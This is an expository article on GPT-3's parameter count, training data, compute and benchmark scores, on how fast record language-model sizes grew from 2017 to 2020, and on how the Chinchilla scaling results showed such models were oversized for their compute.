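The published size of the largest model matches its dimensions.

| Part of GPT-3 | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 96 × 4 × 12,288² | 57.98 billion |
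| Feed-forward | 96 × 8 × 12,288² | 115.96 billion |
| Embedding table | 50,257 × 12,288 | 0.62 billion |
| Position table, biases and normalization | | 0.04 billion |
| Total | | 174.6 billion |

GPT-3 is dense by parameters, because every token passes through all four attention matrices and both feed-forward matrices in every layer. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) called it the "largest known dense language model". Unlike in GPT-2, each token in alternate layers attends only to a band of nearby tokens instead of to the whole text before it. This changes which tokens the model compares, but not which weights it uses. It also saves little computation, since at GPT-3's width, comparing every token with the full context would add only about 1.4%.

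The training text totaled about 500 billion tokens, more than training required. Most of it came from Common Crawl, which Brown and colleagues filtered from 45 TB of compressed text down to 570 GB by keeping pages that resembled better sources. They added an enlarged WebText, two collections of books and English Wikipedia, and sampled what they considered the best sources more often. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times on average, but covered less than half of the Common Crawl text.

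Training the largest GPT-3 model took 3.2 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per training token. That was about nine times as many as T5 and 20 times as many as Turing-NLG. The seven smaller models, which showed how each ability changed with size, added only about 14% to the total.

OpenAI did not follow its own allocation rule exactly. For this much compute, the fitted formula gives an optimal size of roughly 300 to 500 billion parameters, depending on the batch size, with correspondingly less training text. Brown and colleagues do not explain why they chose 175 billion parameters. A smaller model takes less compute to run, and the formulas imply that missing the optimal size by a moderate factor wastes little training compute.

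### Results across the eight sizes

The loss behaved as OpenAI had hoped. It kept to the earlier power law, with only slight deviations, over another hundredfold increase in compute.

The next table gives few-shot scores. TriviaQA consists of factual questions, which GPT-3 had to answer from memory. In QuAC's dialogues, a model answers a student's questions about a passage. ANLI has the same task as MNLI, judging how two sentences relate, but uses examples that people wrote to fool earlier models. Random guessing scores about 33% on ANLI.

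| Parameters | TriviaQA | SuperGLUE | Two-digit addition | QuAC | ANLI, round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0 | 50.2 | 2.0 | 21.6 | 32.1 |
| 350 million | 16.3 | 56.2 | 4.1 | 27.6 | 32.5 |
| 760 million | 26.5 | 56.8 | 3.5 | 32.9 | 30.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1 | 60.0 | 4.5 | 34.2 | 32.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 42.3 | 64.3 | 8.9 | 38.2 | 33.5 |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6 | 63.6 | 11.9 | 39.9 | 33.1 |
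| 13 billion | 57.5 | 66.9 | 55.5 | 40.9 | 33.3 |
| 175 billion | 71.2 | 73.2 | 100.0 | 44.3 | 36.8 |
| Best fine-tuned system | 68.0 | 89.0 | | 74.4 | 73.8 |

Tasks improved with model size in different ways, which nobody could have predicted from the smooth loss curve. Factual recall improved with each increase in size. Accuracy on addition barely improved up to 6.7 billion parameters, then rose from 12% to 100% over the next two model sizes. On ANLI, the seven smaller models did no better than guessing, and the largest did only slightly better.

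GPT-3 had 16 times as many parameters as T5. It was much better at recalling facts, beating the fine-tuned T5's score of 50.1 on TriviaQA, but much worse at SuperGLUE. On SuperGLUE's official test, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, while the fine-tuned T5 scored 88.9. GPT-3's size did not make up for its lack of fine-tuning there, although it did beat a fine-tuned BERT-Large, which scored 69.0.

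One SuperGLUE task, WiC, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than chance, and rephrasing the task did not help. BERT-Large, with about 1/500 of the parameters, scored 69.6% after fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 was generally weak at comparing two pieces of text, which would also fit its ANLI scores.

LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word, had become a test case for scaling. Yonatan Bisk and colleagues cited Turing-NLG's gain of only 1.5 points over Megatron-LM to argue that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot, eight points above Turing-NLG, and 86.4% few-shot. The few-shot result is partly due to the format as well as the model's size, because the examples show the model that the answer is always a single word.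 With such examples, even the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 beat Turing-NLG.

Larger models score higher even without examples, so the gap between few-shot and zero-shot scores measures how much they learn from examples more directly than few-shot scores alone. On SuperGLUE the gap grew from 9.6 points for the smallest model to 15.0 for the largest, which fits the hypothesis that larger models learn more from examples. On TriviaQA it grew from 2.8 points to 15.7 at 13 billion parameters, then shrank to 6.9 at 175 billion. Brown and colleagues wrote only that the gap "often grows" with size. They left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognizes one from its training.

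### Computing, people and money

Training GPT-3 at 16 bytes per parameter takes 2.8 TB of memory before activations, which requires at least 88 of the V100s with the most memory. Brown and colleagues split the model using both tensor and pipeline parallelism. Training would have taken about three months on 1,000 V100s at the per-processor speed achieved with Turing-NLG.

OpenAI got this hardware from Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *Microsoft just built ‘one of the top five most powerful’ supercomputers* (2020), Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 to build supercomputers. In May 2020 Microsoft announced the result, a single system with 10,000 graphics processors and more than 285,000 conventional processor cores. The GPT-3 paper mentions training on "part of a high-bandwidth cluster provided by Microsoft", which was probably this system.

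The project also took more people than GPT-2, with 31 authors on the paper compared with six. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that a participant in a workshop on GPT-3 compared such projects to particle accelerator experiments, because separate teams have to run the hardware, develop the algorithms and look for problems in the model.

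A bug left some test questions in the text OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and Brown and colleagues wrote that retraining the model would cost too much. They instead measured the effect on its test results and found it small for most tests.

The best figures for OpenAI's spending on GPT-3 come from Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), a profile based on more than two dozen interviews. It reports that Amodei led the project with 50 to 60% of the company's computing power, and that the project cost tens of millions of dollars. At the rental prices behind the earlier estimate for Turing-NLG, the final training run would have cost about $2 million to $7 million. The larger figure may include experiments, staff and failed runs.

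### OpenAI's belief in scaling

Statements about scaling in 2020 were confident but measured. Kaplan and colleagues expected larger models to perform better, and OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, called large-scale systems "an important component in training more powerful models" (NDTV, 2020).

Later recollections describe a stronger conviction. Amodei told Big Technology that "very smooth trends" in speech recognition had made a big impression on him at Baidu, where he worked from late 2014. A 2017 paper by Hestness and colleagues partly supports this, citing a 2016 speech paper by Amodei and others as an earlier example of error falling as a power of data size. Jack Clark, who worked with Amodei at OpenAI, recalled that he "looked at this technology and assumed it would work". But in 2026 Amodei himself recalled having given scaling about even odds.

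Karen Hao, author of the 2025 book *Empire of AI*, traces the decision to OpenAI's leaders. In IBM's *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’*, she says that the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, believed a large enough network with enough data would develop humanlike intelligence. By her account, Altman saw scaling as the fastest way to dominate the field, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, focused on making it happen.

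These accounts date from after GPT-3's success, so they may overstate how confident people were beforehand. The papers of 2020 are better evidence of what OpenAI knew when it trained the model. Loss had followed a power law up to 1.5 billion parameters, but nobody had tested whether useful abilities would keep improving over the next hundredfold increase in size.

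## How fast the sizes grew, compared with earlier neural networks

Between June 2017 and May 2020, eight models in turn held the record for the largest dense transformer language model. The table lists them with the other large transformers of those years. In the last column, the "usual list" means GPT-3 and the models whose sizes Brown and colleagues cite as the history leading up to it.

| Reported | Model | Parameters | Record? | On the usual list? |
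|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Original transformer, big | 0.213 billion | Yes | Yes |
| April 2018 | Chen and colleagues' translation model | 0.375 billion | No (translation) | No |
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | 0.117 billion | No | Yes |
| August 2018 | 64-layer character model | 0.235 billion | Yes | No |
| September 2018 | Baevski and Auli's comparison model | 0.533 billion | Yes | No |
| October 2018 | BERT, larger version | 0.340 billion | No | Yes |
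| November 2018 | Mesh-TensorFlow language model | 4.9 billion | Yes | No |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 1.56 billion | No | Yes |
| July 2019 | GPipe translation model | 6 billion | No (translation) | No |
| August 2019 | Megatron-LM | 8.3 billion | Yes | Yes |
| October 2019 | T5 | 11 billion | Yes | Yes |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | 17 billion | Yes | Yes |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | Yes | Yes |

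The usual list of models makes the growth look steadier than it was. It omits three of the eight transformers that set a size record, and it includes GPT-1, BERT and GPT-2, each smaller than a transformer already reported. When all eight are counted, the largest size rose ninefold between September and November 2018, 3.5-fold over the next 15 months, and tenfold between February and May 2020. The ninefold and tenfold jumps account for about two thirds of the doublings from the original transformer to GPT-3.

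### Doubling times

If a size grows from N₁ to N₂ in t months, its average doubling time over that period is

t / log₂(N₂ / N₁).

Turing-NLG appeared 32 months after the original transformer and was 80 times its size. That is 6.3 doublings, which gives a doubling time of 5.1 months. The next table gives doubling times from other starting points, including three recurrent networks (LSTMs) that Jozefowicz and colleagues reported in February 2016.

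| Starting model | Parameters | Doubling time to Turing-NLG | Doubling time to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.117 billion | 2.8 months | 2.2 months |
| GPT-2 | 1.56 billion | 3.5 months | 2.2 months |
| Original transformer, big | 0.213 billion | 5.1 months | 3.6 months |
| Mesh-TensorFlow language model | 4.9 billion | 8.4 months | 3.5 months |
| Best single LSTM of 2016 | 1.04 billion | 12 months | 6.9 months |
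| Two-layer LSTM of 2016 | 1.8 billion | 15 months | 7.7 months |
| Largest LSTM of 2016 | 3.3 billion | 20 months | 8.9 months |

The estimates up to Turing-NLG differ by a factor of seven. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, starts from GPT-1 and describes a 1,000-fold increase in two years, though GPT-3 was about 1,500 times the size of GPT-1. Starting from GPT-1 makes growth look faster than starting from the original transformer, which came out a year earlier, because GPT-1 had little more than half as many parameters. This choice shortens the period by 12 months and nearly doubles the measured increase.

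Starting from Google's 4.9-billion-parameter model has the opposite effect, because it came just after a jump. Turing-NLG is only 1.8 doublings larger. With so few doublings, a single model can greatly change the result. Extending the period by three months to include GPT-3 cuts the doubling time from 8.4 months to 3.5.

The LSTM figures depend on what counts as a parameter, because most of those networks' parameters were entries in word tables. If only the weights in the layers are counted, size grew from 151 million parameters in 2016 to 17.0 billion in Turing-NLG, a doubling time of 7 months. That is much closer to the doubling time of 4.9 months found by the same count when starting from the original transformer.

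A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all the record sizes depends less on the first and last records. It gives a doubling time of 4.4 months for the seven records through Turing-NLG, and 3.8 months with GPT-3 included. But seven or eight points are very few, and Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, advise against fitting trends to record-setting systems because such systems reflect unusually expensive efforts and outliers tend to dominate the result. In their own data on training compute, including two game-playing systems noticeably slowed the record trend after 2015.

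The choice of endpoints matters most for forecasts. Three years after Turing-NLG, the largest model would have had more than 100 trillion parameters if growth had continued at the rate measured from GPT-1, but only about 340 billion at the rate measured from Google's 4.9-billion-parameter model. The largest dense language model described by then was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion.

### Two studies of model size since 1952

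In 2021, Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI models, published parameter counts for 139 systems dating from 1952 onward. It estimated by eye that model sizes in every field doubled every 18 to 24 months from 2000 until sometime between 2016 and 2018. Language models then began to grow much faster. Epoch AI's estimate of their new doubling time is rough, given as 3 to 5 months in one passage of the article and 4 to 8 months elsewhere.

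The researchers saw no similar change in 2011 and 2012, when neural networks began to overtake other methods in image recognition. They took this as weak evidence that deep learning succeeded because steadily growing networks eventually became large enough to outperform the alternatives, not because of a sudden algorithmic advance.

The choice of systems was partly subjective and favored academic papers, English-language papers and systems the researchers found interesting. It also favored papers whose parameter counts were easy to find, such as those written to test how large a model could be. That last bias could make recent growth look faster than it was.

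Villalobos and colleagues extended the dataset to 238 systems in 2022 and used stricter rules. A system had to meet at least one of four conditions:

- its paper had more than 1,000 citations,
- it had widely accepted historical importance,
- it improved the best result on a relevant benchmark or task, or
- someone had deployed it in an important setting, such as a major search engine.

The lines were fitted to the logarithm of model size, using only the largest model from each paper. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in log size that each line accounts for.

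| Systems | Number | Doubling time | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2018 | 109 | 39.1 months | 0.62 |
| 2018 to 2022, all | 129 | 4.2 months | 0.31 |
| 2018 to 2022, below 20 billion parameters | 102 | 8 months | 0.25 |
| 2018 to 2022, above 70 billion parameters | 27 | No trend | 0.00 |

The fits after 2018 are weak. Even the best leaves more than two thirds of the variation unexplained, so a system's date is a poor guide to its size. The average growth rate is less uncertain than this suggests. For a single trend, Villalobos and colleagues give a doubling time of 3.5 to 4.3 months. But that range applies only if a single trend is the right description. Treating the very large models as a separate group raises the estimate from 4 months to 8, far outside that range.

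The 8-month figure from Villalobos and colleagues is better evidence of how fast ordinary notable systems grew than of how fast the largest ones did, which was faster. It leaves out GPT-3 and all the later models of that size. Because those models date from 2020 onward, removing them is bound to flatten the trend line. Villalobos and colleagues also warn that splitting a small sample by both date and size risks overfitting.

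### The disagreement about earlier growth

For the years before the acceleration, the first study gives 18 to 24 months and the second gives 39 months. This difference needs an explanation because the studies share researchers and much of their data.

Most of the difference between the two rates probably comes from the periods they cover. The faster rate applies from 2000, while the slower one is an average from 1952. In the second study, sizes rose from about 10 parameters to 30 million over 66 years, or 21.5 doublings. If sizes doubled every 21 months from 2000 to 2018, about ten of those doublings happened in those 18 years. That leaves eleven for the previous 48 years, or one every 51 months. Both rates can therefore be roughly right. Neither study tested this explanation, however, and fitting a line by calculation instead of by eye, or adding about 100 systems, could also have changed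 the result.

There is little data for the early decades. About 80% of the systems in the larger dataset date from after 2010, and Villalobos and colleagues consider the dataset reliable only for the most recent decade. This matters because the size of the acceleration depends on the earlier growth rate used for comparison. Growth after 2018 was nine times as fast as growth with a doubling time of 39 months, but only five times as fast as growth with a doubling time of 21 months.

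Newer versions of the dataset have not resolved the question. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), which uses Epoch AI's data, reports that parameter counts have doubled about once a year since 2010. This average is not a revised estimate for 2017 to 2020, because it combines slower growth before 2018, rapid growth afterward, and a reversal in 2023, when, by Erdil's estimate, the leading models became much smaller than GPT-4.

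By November 2026 the dataset covered more than 3,700 systems, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, but that page gives no new growth rate for parameters. The criteria for notability have also changed, and a system now qualifies if it cost more than a million dollars to train. Any new estimate of the trend would need to account for models included only because they were expensive.

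### Vision models

Image-recognition networks grew more steadily than language models. Villalobos and colleagues found that the size of these networks increased by seven orders of magnitude between 1950 and 2022, at a fairly constant pace. Their growth sped up after 2018, but less than that of language models, while the growth of game-playing systems slowed.

Part of the difference is that image networks can use a lot of computation with few parameters. They typically apply the same small filter at many positions in a picture, so each parameter takes part in many calculations. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) counts 11.4 billion multiply-and-add operations per image for a version of ResNet, an image classifier with about 60 million parameters. That is about 190 operations per parameter, while a dense transformer does one per parameter for each token.

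The two fields differed less in training compute. According to Epoch AI, the largest vision and language models used similar amounts before 2020, and language models used more only afterward. Epoch AI's 2021 article suggested, but did not test, other possible reasons for the difference in size. Language networks might benefit more from additional parameters, image networks might have too little training data, or language researchers might have had more resources.

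### Training compute

In a 2018 OpenAI analysis, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. In a 2019 addendum, Girish Sastry and other OpenAI researchers found a doubling time of about two years for earlier decades. Later researchers estimated different doubling times for the years after 2012.

| Study | What it measured | Period | Doubling time |
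|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Well-known, compute-intensive results | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Milestone systems before deep learning | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Regular-scale systems | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Unusually large systems | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months |

OpenAI fitted its trend to only 15 systems. Sevilla and colleagues used 123 and argued that there were two trends after 2015. In 2015, with the Go-playing system AlphaGo, large companies began to train a few systems with 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems of the time. A single line fitted to both groups is too steep if it ends among the new large systems. Sevilla and colleagues chose the large systems by eye before finding a statistical threshold that matched their choice, so they were not confident about the division.

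From 2009 to 2022, the estimated doubling time for compute was 4.8 months for language models and 6.0 months for vision models, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. The two fields differed much less in compute growth than in parameter counts.

Training compute began to grow faster around 2010 and took another step up in late 2015, while growth in parameter counts sped up only between 2016 and 2018. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects growing interest in language models, which have many parameters for the compute they use. Game-playing systems have few. The largest training runs of 2017 produced AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and Epoch AI notes that most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data, so such a run could set a compute record without a large network. When companies began to use similar amounts of compute to train language models,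 the largest parameter counts rose quickly.

### Explanations for the acceleration

The transformer design is an obvious possible cause of the growth, but the timing only partly supports this. The largest dense transformer grew just 2.5-fold in the 15 months after the design appeared. Chen and colleagues' comparison also suggests a limited direct effect, since their recurrent network translated slightly better than a transformer of the same size, though it needed about twice as many processors. A twofold saving allows roughly one doubling of compute, while the record size doubled almost ten times. The advantage may have been greater for larger models or longer texts, so the design probably made larger models easier to train but was not enough to cause the growth.

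Pretraining gave developers a reason to build large models, because one training run could serve many tasks. This helps explain why sizes kept growing after November 2018, but not the jump that month. Google's team trained its 4.9-billion-parameter model for benchmarks and never adapted it to other tasks. That model had probably overfitted its benchmark, which left little reason to build a larger one for the same purpose. General web text removed that limit, and developers trained all the later record-size models on it.

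Model parallelism was necessary for every record from 4.9 billion parameters onward, since one processor could train only about 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters with Adam. Its timing also fits the first jump. But by mid-2019 Huang and colleagues had fitted an 83.9-billion-parameter transformer into memory, five times the size of the later Turing-NLG, so something other than the software's capacity must have limited the records of 8 to 17 billion parameters.

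At the rental prices Strubell and colleagues used, GPT-3's final training run would have cost roughly 7,000 times as much as training the big version of the original transformer. OpenAI estimated that the original transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train, or 7.7 × 10¹⁸ operations. GPT-3 took about 40,000 times as many. Higher spending therefore accounts for most of the increase in compute, and faster and cheaper hardware accounts for the rest.

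Efficiency gains were small by comparison. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months. At that rate, efficiency would improve less than fivefold in three years. Progress on image classification may also be a poor guide to progress on language models.

Ordinary growth in AI budgets doesn't explain a 7,000-fold increase either. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, or about 14-fold in three years. Language models could grow so much faster because they started out far smaller than the largest AI projects.

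OpenAI listed the original transformer among recent results that needed only modest compute. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind reported four months after the transformer, took more than 20,000 times as much. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used for the largest AI training runs less than doubled between 2018 and 2021. GPT-3 needed only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Most of the rapid growth in language models therefore happened while they still used less compute than game-playing systems already had.

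If language models were catching up with the largest AI systems, their growth should have slowed once they did, and Epoch AI's 2024 analysis found such a slowdown. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017 to May 2024, doubling every 3.7 months. For the ten largest language models at each date, growth slowed around mid-2020 to about fivefold a year, close to the rate for the largest AI systems as a whole. The date of the slowdown is uncertain by more than a year in each direction, but Epoch AI's more recent estimate for the years since 2020 is also about fivefold a year.

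After that point, further growth depended on increasing the compute used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* identifies larger numbers of processors as probably the main source of that increase since 2018, followed by longer training runs and faster hardware. In one Epoch AI analysis, processor numbers account for about 40% of the growth in compute for the ten largest systems at each date and 48% for the five largest.

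Catching up best explains the speed of the growth, because it accounts for both the unusual rate and the later slowdown. It does not explain why companies chose to spend the money on language. The results from pretraining and, in GPT-3's case, OpenAI's scaling laws are a more convincing explanation for that choice, because they gave developers reasons to expect a return.

### Was GPT-3 a break in the trend?

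GPT-3 raised the record size tenfold in a little over three months. Such jumps were rare. Villalobos and colleagues count three earlier ones among language models, and only word2vec's came after 2010. They do not count the equally sudden ninefold jump of November 2018.

GPT-3 stands out more for its size than for its training compute. Its compute was close to AlphaGo Zero's, and it had a nearer precedent in Meena, a Google chatbot from January 2020 with 2.6 billion parameters. Lyzhov estimated that training Meena took 1.8 × 10²³ operations, more than half as many as GPT-3. A reader pointed out that Lyzhov had confused processor chips with boards in a similar estimate, so the true figure may be about half as high. Even then, Meena would have used more than a quarter of GPT-3's compute with 1.5% of its parameters. The jump in parameters was especially large because OpenAI put so much of its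 compute into size.

Growth slowed after GPT-3. Microsoft and Nvidia announced their 530-billion-parameter model in October 2021, 17 months after GPT-3, which gives a doubling time of about 11 months. Villalobos and colleagues found no growth in size through 2022 among all systems above 70 billion parameters. GPT-3 looks more like a one-time jump in size than the start of faster growth.

It also left a gap, with many later published models below 20 billion parameters or above 70 billion but very few in between. To test whether the gap could be due to chance, Villalobos and colleagues fitted a single exponential trend with random scatter and used it to generate 10,000 artificial datasets. They put the probability of such a wide gap at about 1 in 100,000, which is too small for 10,000 datasets to measure directly. For language models alone, the probability was 2%, which is still low but much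 weaker evidence against chance. That estimate also assumes that sizes scatter evenly around one trend.

Some models fell within this range. Anthropic had trained a 52-billion-parameter model that did not meet the selection rules, and some developers had trained models of this size as smaller versions of larger ones. The gap had also shrunk, from a full order of magnitude at first to about half of one by 2022.

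One possible cause is technical. A server with 8 or 16 processors could train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters, and Turing-NLG was already close to that limit. A larger model had to be split across servers, which took a lot of extra engineering. Once a team had done that work, it had little reason to stop at 30 or 40 billion. But the developers whom Villalobos and colleagues consulted did not mention this as a major factor. EleutherAI, a research collective, said instead that it stopped at 20 billion because a model of that size could run on a single processor after training.

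Villalobos and colleagues found more support for an explanation based on competition. After GPT-3, a team that wanted the best general language model had to build one of similar size or find a substantially better method. Most models above the gap set new records for generating English or Chinese text, while those below it usually served narrower purposes, such as Arabic or Japanese text, or tested new methods. A weakness of this explanation is that word2vec's tenfold jump in 2013 left no gap. However, word vectors were cheap to train, so other researchers could easily match their size, while matching GPT-3 took millions of dollars.

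## How later results judged these sizes

After GPT-3, several companies trained dense models of similar or larger size, most of them on about 300 billion tokens. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind concluded that these models were far too large for the amount of text they were trained on. They estimated that the best model for GPT-3's training compute would have had about 50 billion parameters instead of 175 billion. The largest dense model that spring had 540 billion parameters, and developers have since used most of their additional computation for things other than making dense models larger.

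### Three ways to find the best size

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues asked which combination of parameters N and training tokens D gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute C. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the answer in three ways:

1. They trained models of each size for four different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
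2. They picked nine amounts of compute and spent each on models of many sizes. Loss plotted against size forms a valley, and the bottom of the valley is the best size for that amount.
3. They fitted a formula to all the results:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

Here E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

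Each method gives an exponent a for the rule N ∝ C^a, where N is the number of parameters and C is the training compute. The three exponents were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with 0.73 in OpenAI's 2020 rule. With an exponent of 0.5, ten times the compute means 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens, so the ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant. The first method gives a ratio of 20 to 22 tokens per parameter for every model size from 400 million to 10 trillion parameters.

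If D = 20N, the usual estimate C = 6ND becomes 120N², and the best size is

N = √(C / 120).

Doubling a model's size therefore takes four times the compute. A trillion-parameter model would need 21 trillion tokens and about 400 times as much compute as GPT-3.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind had used 5.76 × 10²³ operations to train Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, on 300 billion tokens. For that much compute, the formula gives a best size of 69 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens and compared it with Gopher.

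MMLU consists of exam-like questions on 57 subjects, BIG-bench is a varied collection of tasks, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Parameters | MMLU | BIG-bench | LAMBADA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 67.6 | 65.1 | 77.4 | 81.8 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 43.9 | | 76.2 | 81.0 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 60.0 | 54.4 | 74.5 | 81.8 |
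| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | | | 76.6 | 82.0 |

Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and did worse on four. It needs only a quarter of the memory and computation that Gopher needs to run. On LAMBADA, where size had seemed valuable in 2020, a model three times as large as GPT-3 scored only 0.4 points higher than GPT-3, and Chinchilla beat both.

The two DeepMind models differed in more than size and training length. Chinchilla used a slightly different optimizer, vocabulary and mix of text. It was also trained on four times as much text, which was more likely to include some of the test material. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore gave less weight to its lower perplexity than to tests such as MMLU. They had only these two runs at large scale, but Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU with a quarter of the parameters, which is hard to attribute to such details.

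### Why the 2020 rule favored larger models

Hoffmann and colleagues thought the 2020 rule was wrong mainly because of the learning rate schedule. OpenAI had set the schedule in every run for about 130 billion tokens, and estimated the results of shorter runs from losses measured partway through. The learning rate was still high at those points, so short runs looked worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length.

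Later experiments did not support this explanation. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's setup and then changed one thing at a time, using more than 900 training runs. The table gives their results on a dataset of filtered web text.

| Cumulative change | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's setup | 0.84 |
| Count the last layer's computation | 0.71 |
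| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with no decay | 0.50 |

The last layer, which scores candidates for the next token, accounts for about 10% of the arithmetic in the largest models Porian and colleagues trained and about 90% in the smallest. OpenAI had left this layer out of its count of the arithmetic, which made small models seem to need much less computation than they did.

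OpenAI started training every model with a warmup of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, during which the learning rate rose from zero. Small models could reach their best trade-off between size and text before the warmup ended, so they needed extra text to make up for it. Larger runs did not need this extra text, so the best amount of text seemed to grow slowly with compute. Small models also did badly with OpenAI's large batches, which left them only a few hundred training steps.

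Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute more of the gap to how OpenAI counted parameters. They used Chinchilla's formula to simulate training runs for models of OpenAI's sizes, left out the embedding parameters as OpenAI had done, and fitted a new exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. In a small experiment with five real models, the exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

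The two accounts overlap, because leaving out the embedding table usually means leaving out the last layer's computation too. They differ on how much else was wrong, partly because they start from different figures. OpenAI's raw exponent was 0.88, which its researchers lowered to 0.73 by correcting for batch size. Porian and colleagues tried to explain the 0.88, and Pearce and Song the 0.73. Both studies found that learning-rate decay had little effect, and both arrived at exponents near Chinchilla's 0.50.

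### An error in the third method

The Chinchilla study had a mistake of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of its data points from a published chart and refitted the formula. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which contradicted the other two methods and the way DeepMind had trained Chinchilla itself. The new fit was

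L = 1.817 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366,

which implies about 20.

Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that their fitting software had stopped too early because they had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. The same problem had produced a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent, a precision that would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check with a more exact reading of the chart and found a range more than 40 times as wide, centered on 0.50.

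The correction strengthened the main result by bringing all three methods into agreement, but the best ratio is not always 20 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which better training text lowered it. Researchers also disagree about what happens at larger scales. Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs of a curve in their results, which suggested that even their rule might recommend models that were too large. *Skaling* (2026) finds the opposite in a different set of training runs, with the best ratio falling as compute grows. At 2 × 10²⁵ operations, it estimates a ratio of 20 to 40, while Chinchilla's formula gives about 380 on the same data.

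GPT-3 was too large for its training compute under either view. If the best ratio of training tokens to parameters fell as compute grew, reaching 20 to 40 at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, it was above that range at GPT-3's much smaller amount of compute.

### Tokens per parameter of the record models

The table's token counts for Megatron-LM, T5 and GPT-3 come from *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023). Its last column uses the formula N = √(C / 120).

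| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Best size for the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh-TensorFlow language model | 4.9 billion | About 8 billion | 1.6 | 1.4 billion |
| Megatron-LM | 8.3 billion | 157 billion | 19 | 8.1 billion |
| T5 | 11 billion | 1 trillion | 91 | Not comparable |
| Turing-NLG | 17.2 billion | 157 billion | 9 | 12 billion |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 51 billion |
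| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 85 billion |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 145 billion |

Megatron-LM was almost exactly the recommended size, apparently by accident, since Nvidia had chosen the size to set a record. Turing-NLG was about one and a half times the recommended size, and GPT-3 was more than three times. Google's 4.9-billion-parameter model of 2018 was also more than three times the recommended size, which fits the earlier evidence that it had overfitted.

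Being too large hurt quality less than these factors suggest. According to the corrected formula, a 51-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens would have had a loss of 1.99, compared with 2.01 for GPT-3. OpenAI could have reached GPT-3's loss with about 40% less compute. The saving would have been only about 5% for Turing-NLG, but about two thirds for Megatron-Turing NLG. These figures are rough, because the formula was fitted to far smaller models. The extra size wasted more compute after training, since GPT-3 takes more than three times as much computation per token as the 51-billion-parameter model would.

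OpenAI would also have needed more text. It had collected about 500 billion tokens, half of what the smaller model called for.

Counting repeated text makes the older models look better matched to their data than they were. Every run in the Chinchilla study used less than one full pass through the training text, while Megatron-LM made a little over four passes through its dataset. Counting each token once, Megatron-LM had between four and five tokens per parameter, and Turing-NLG had about two if Microsoft used the same amount of text. Training on the same text again still helps, but the Chinchilla study did not measure how much.

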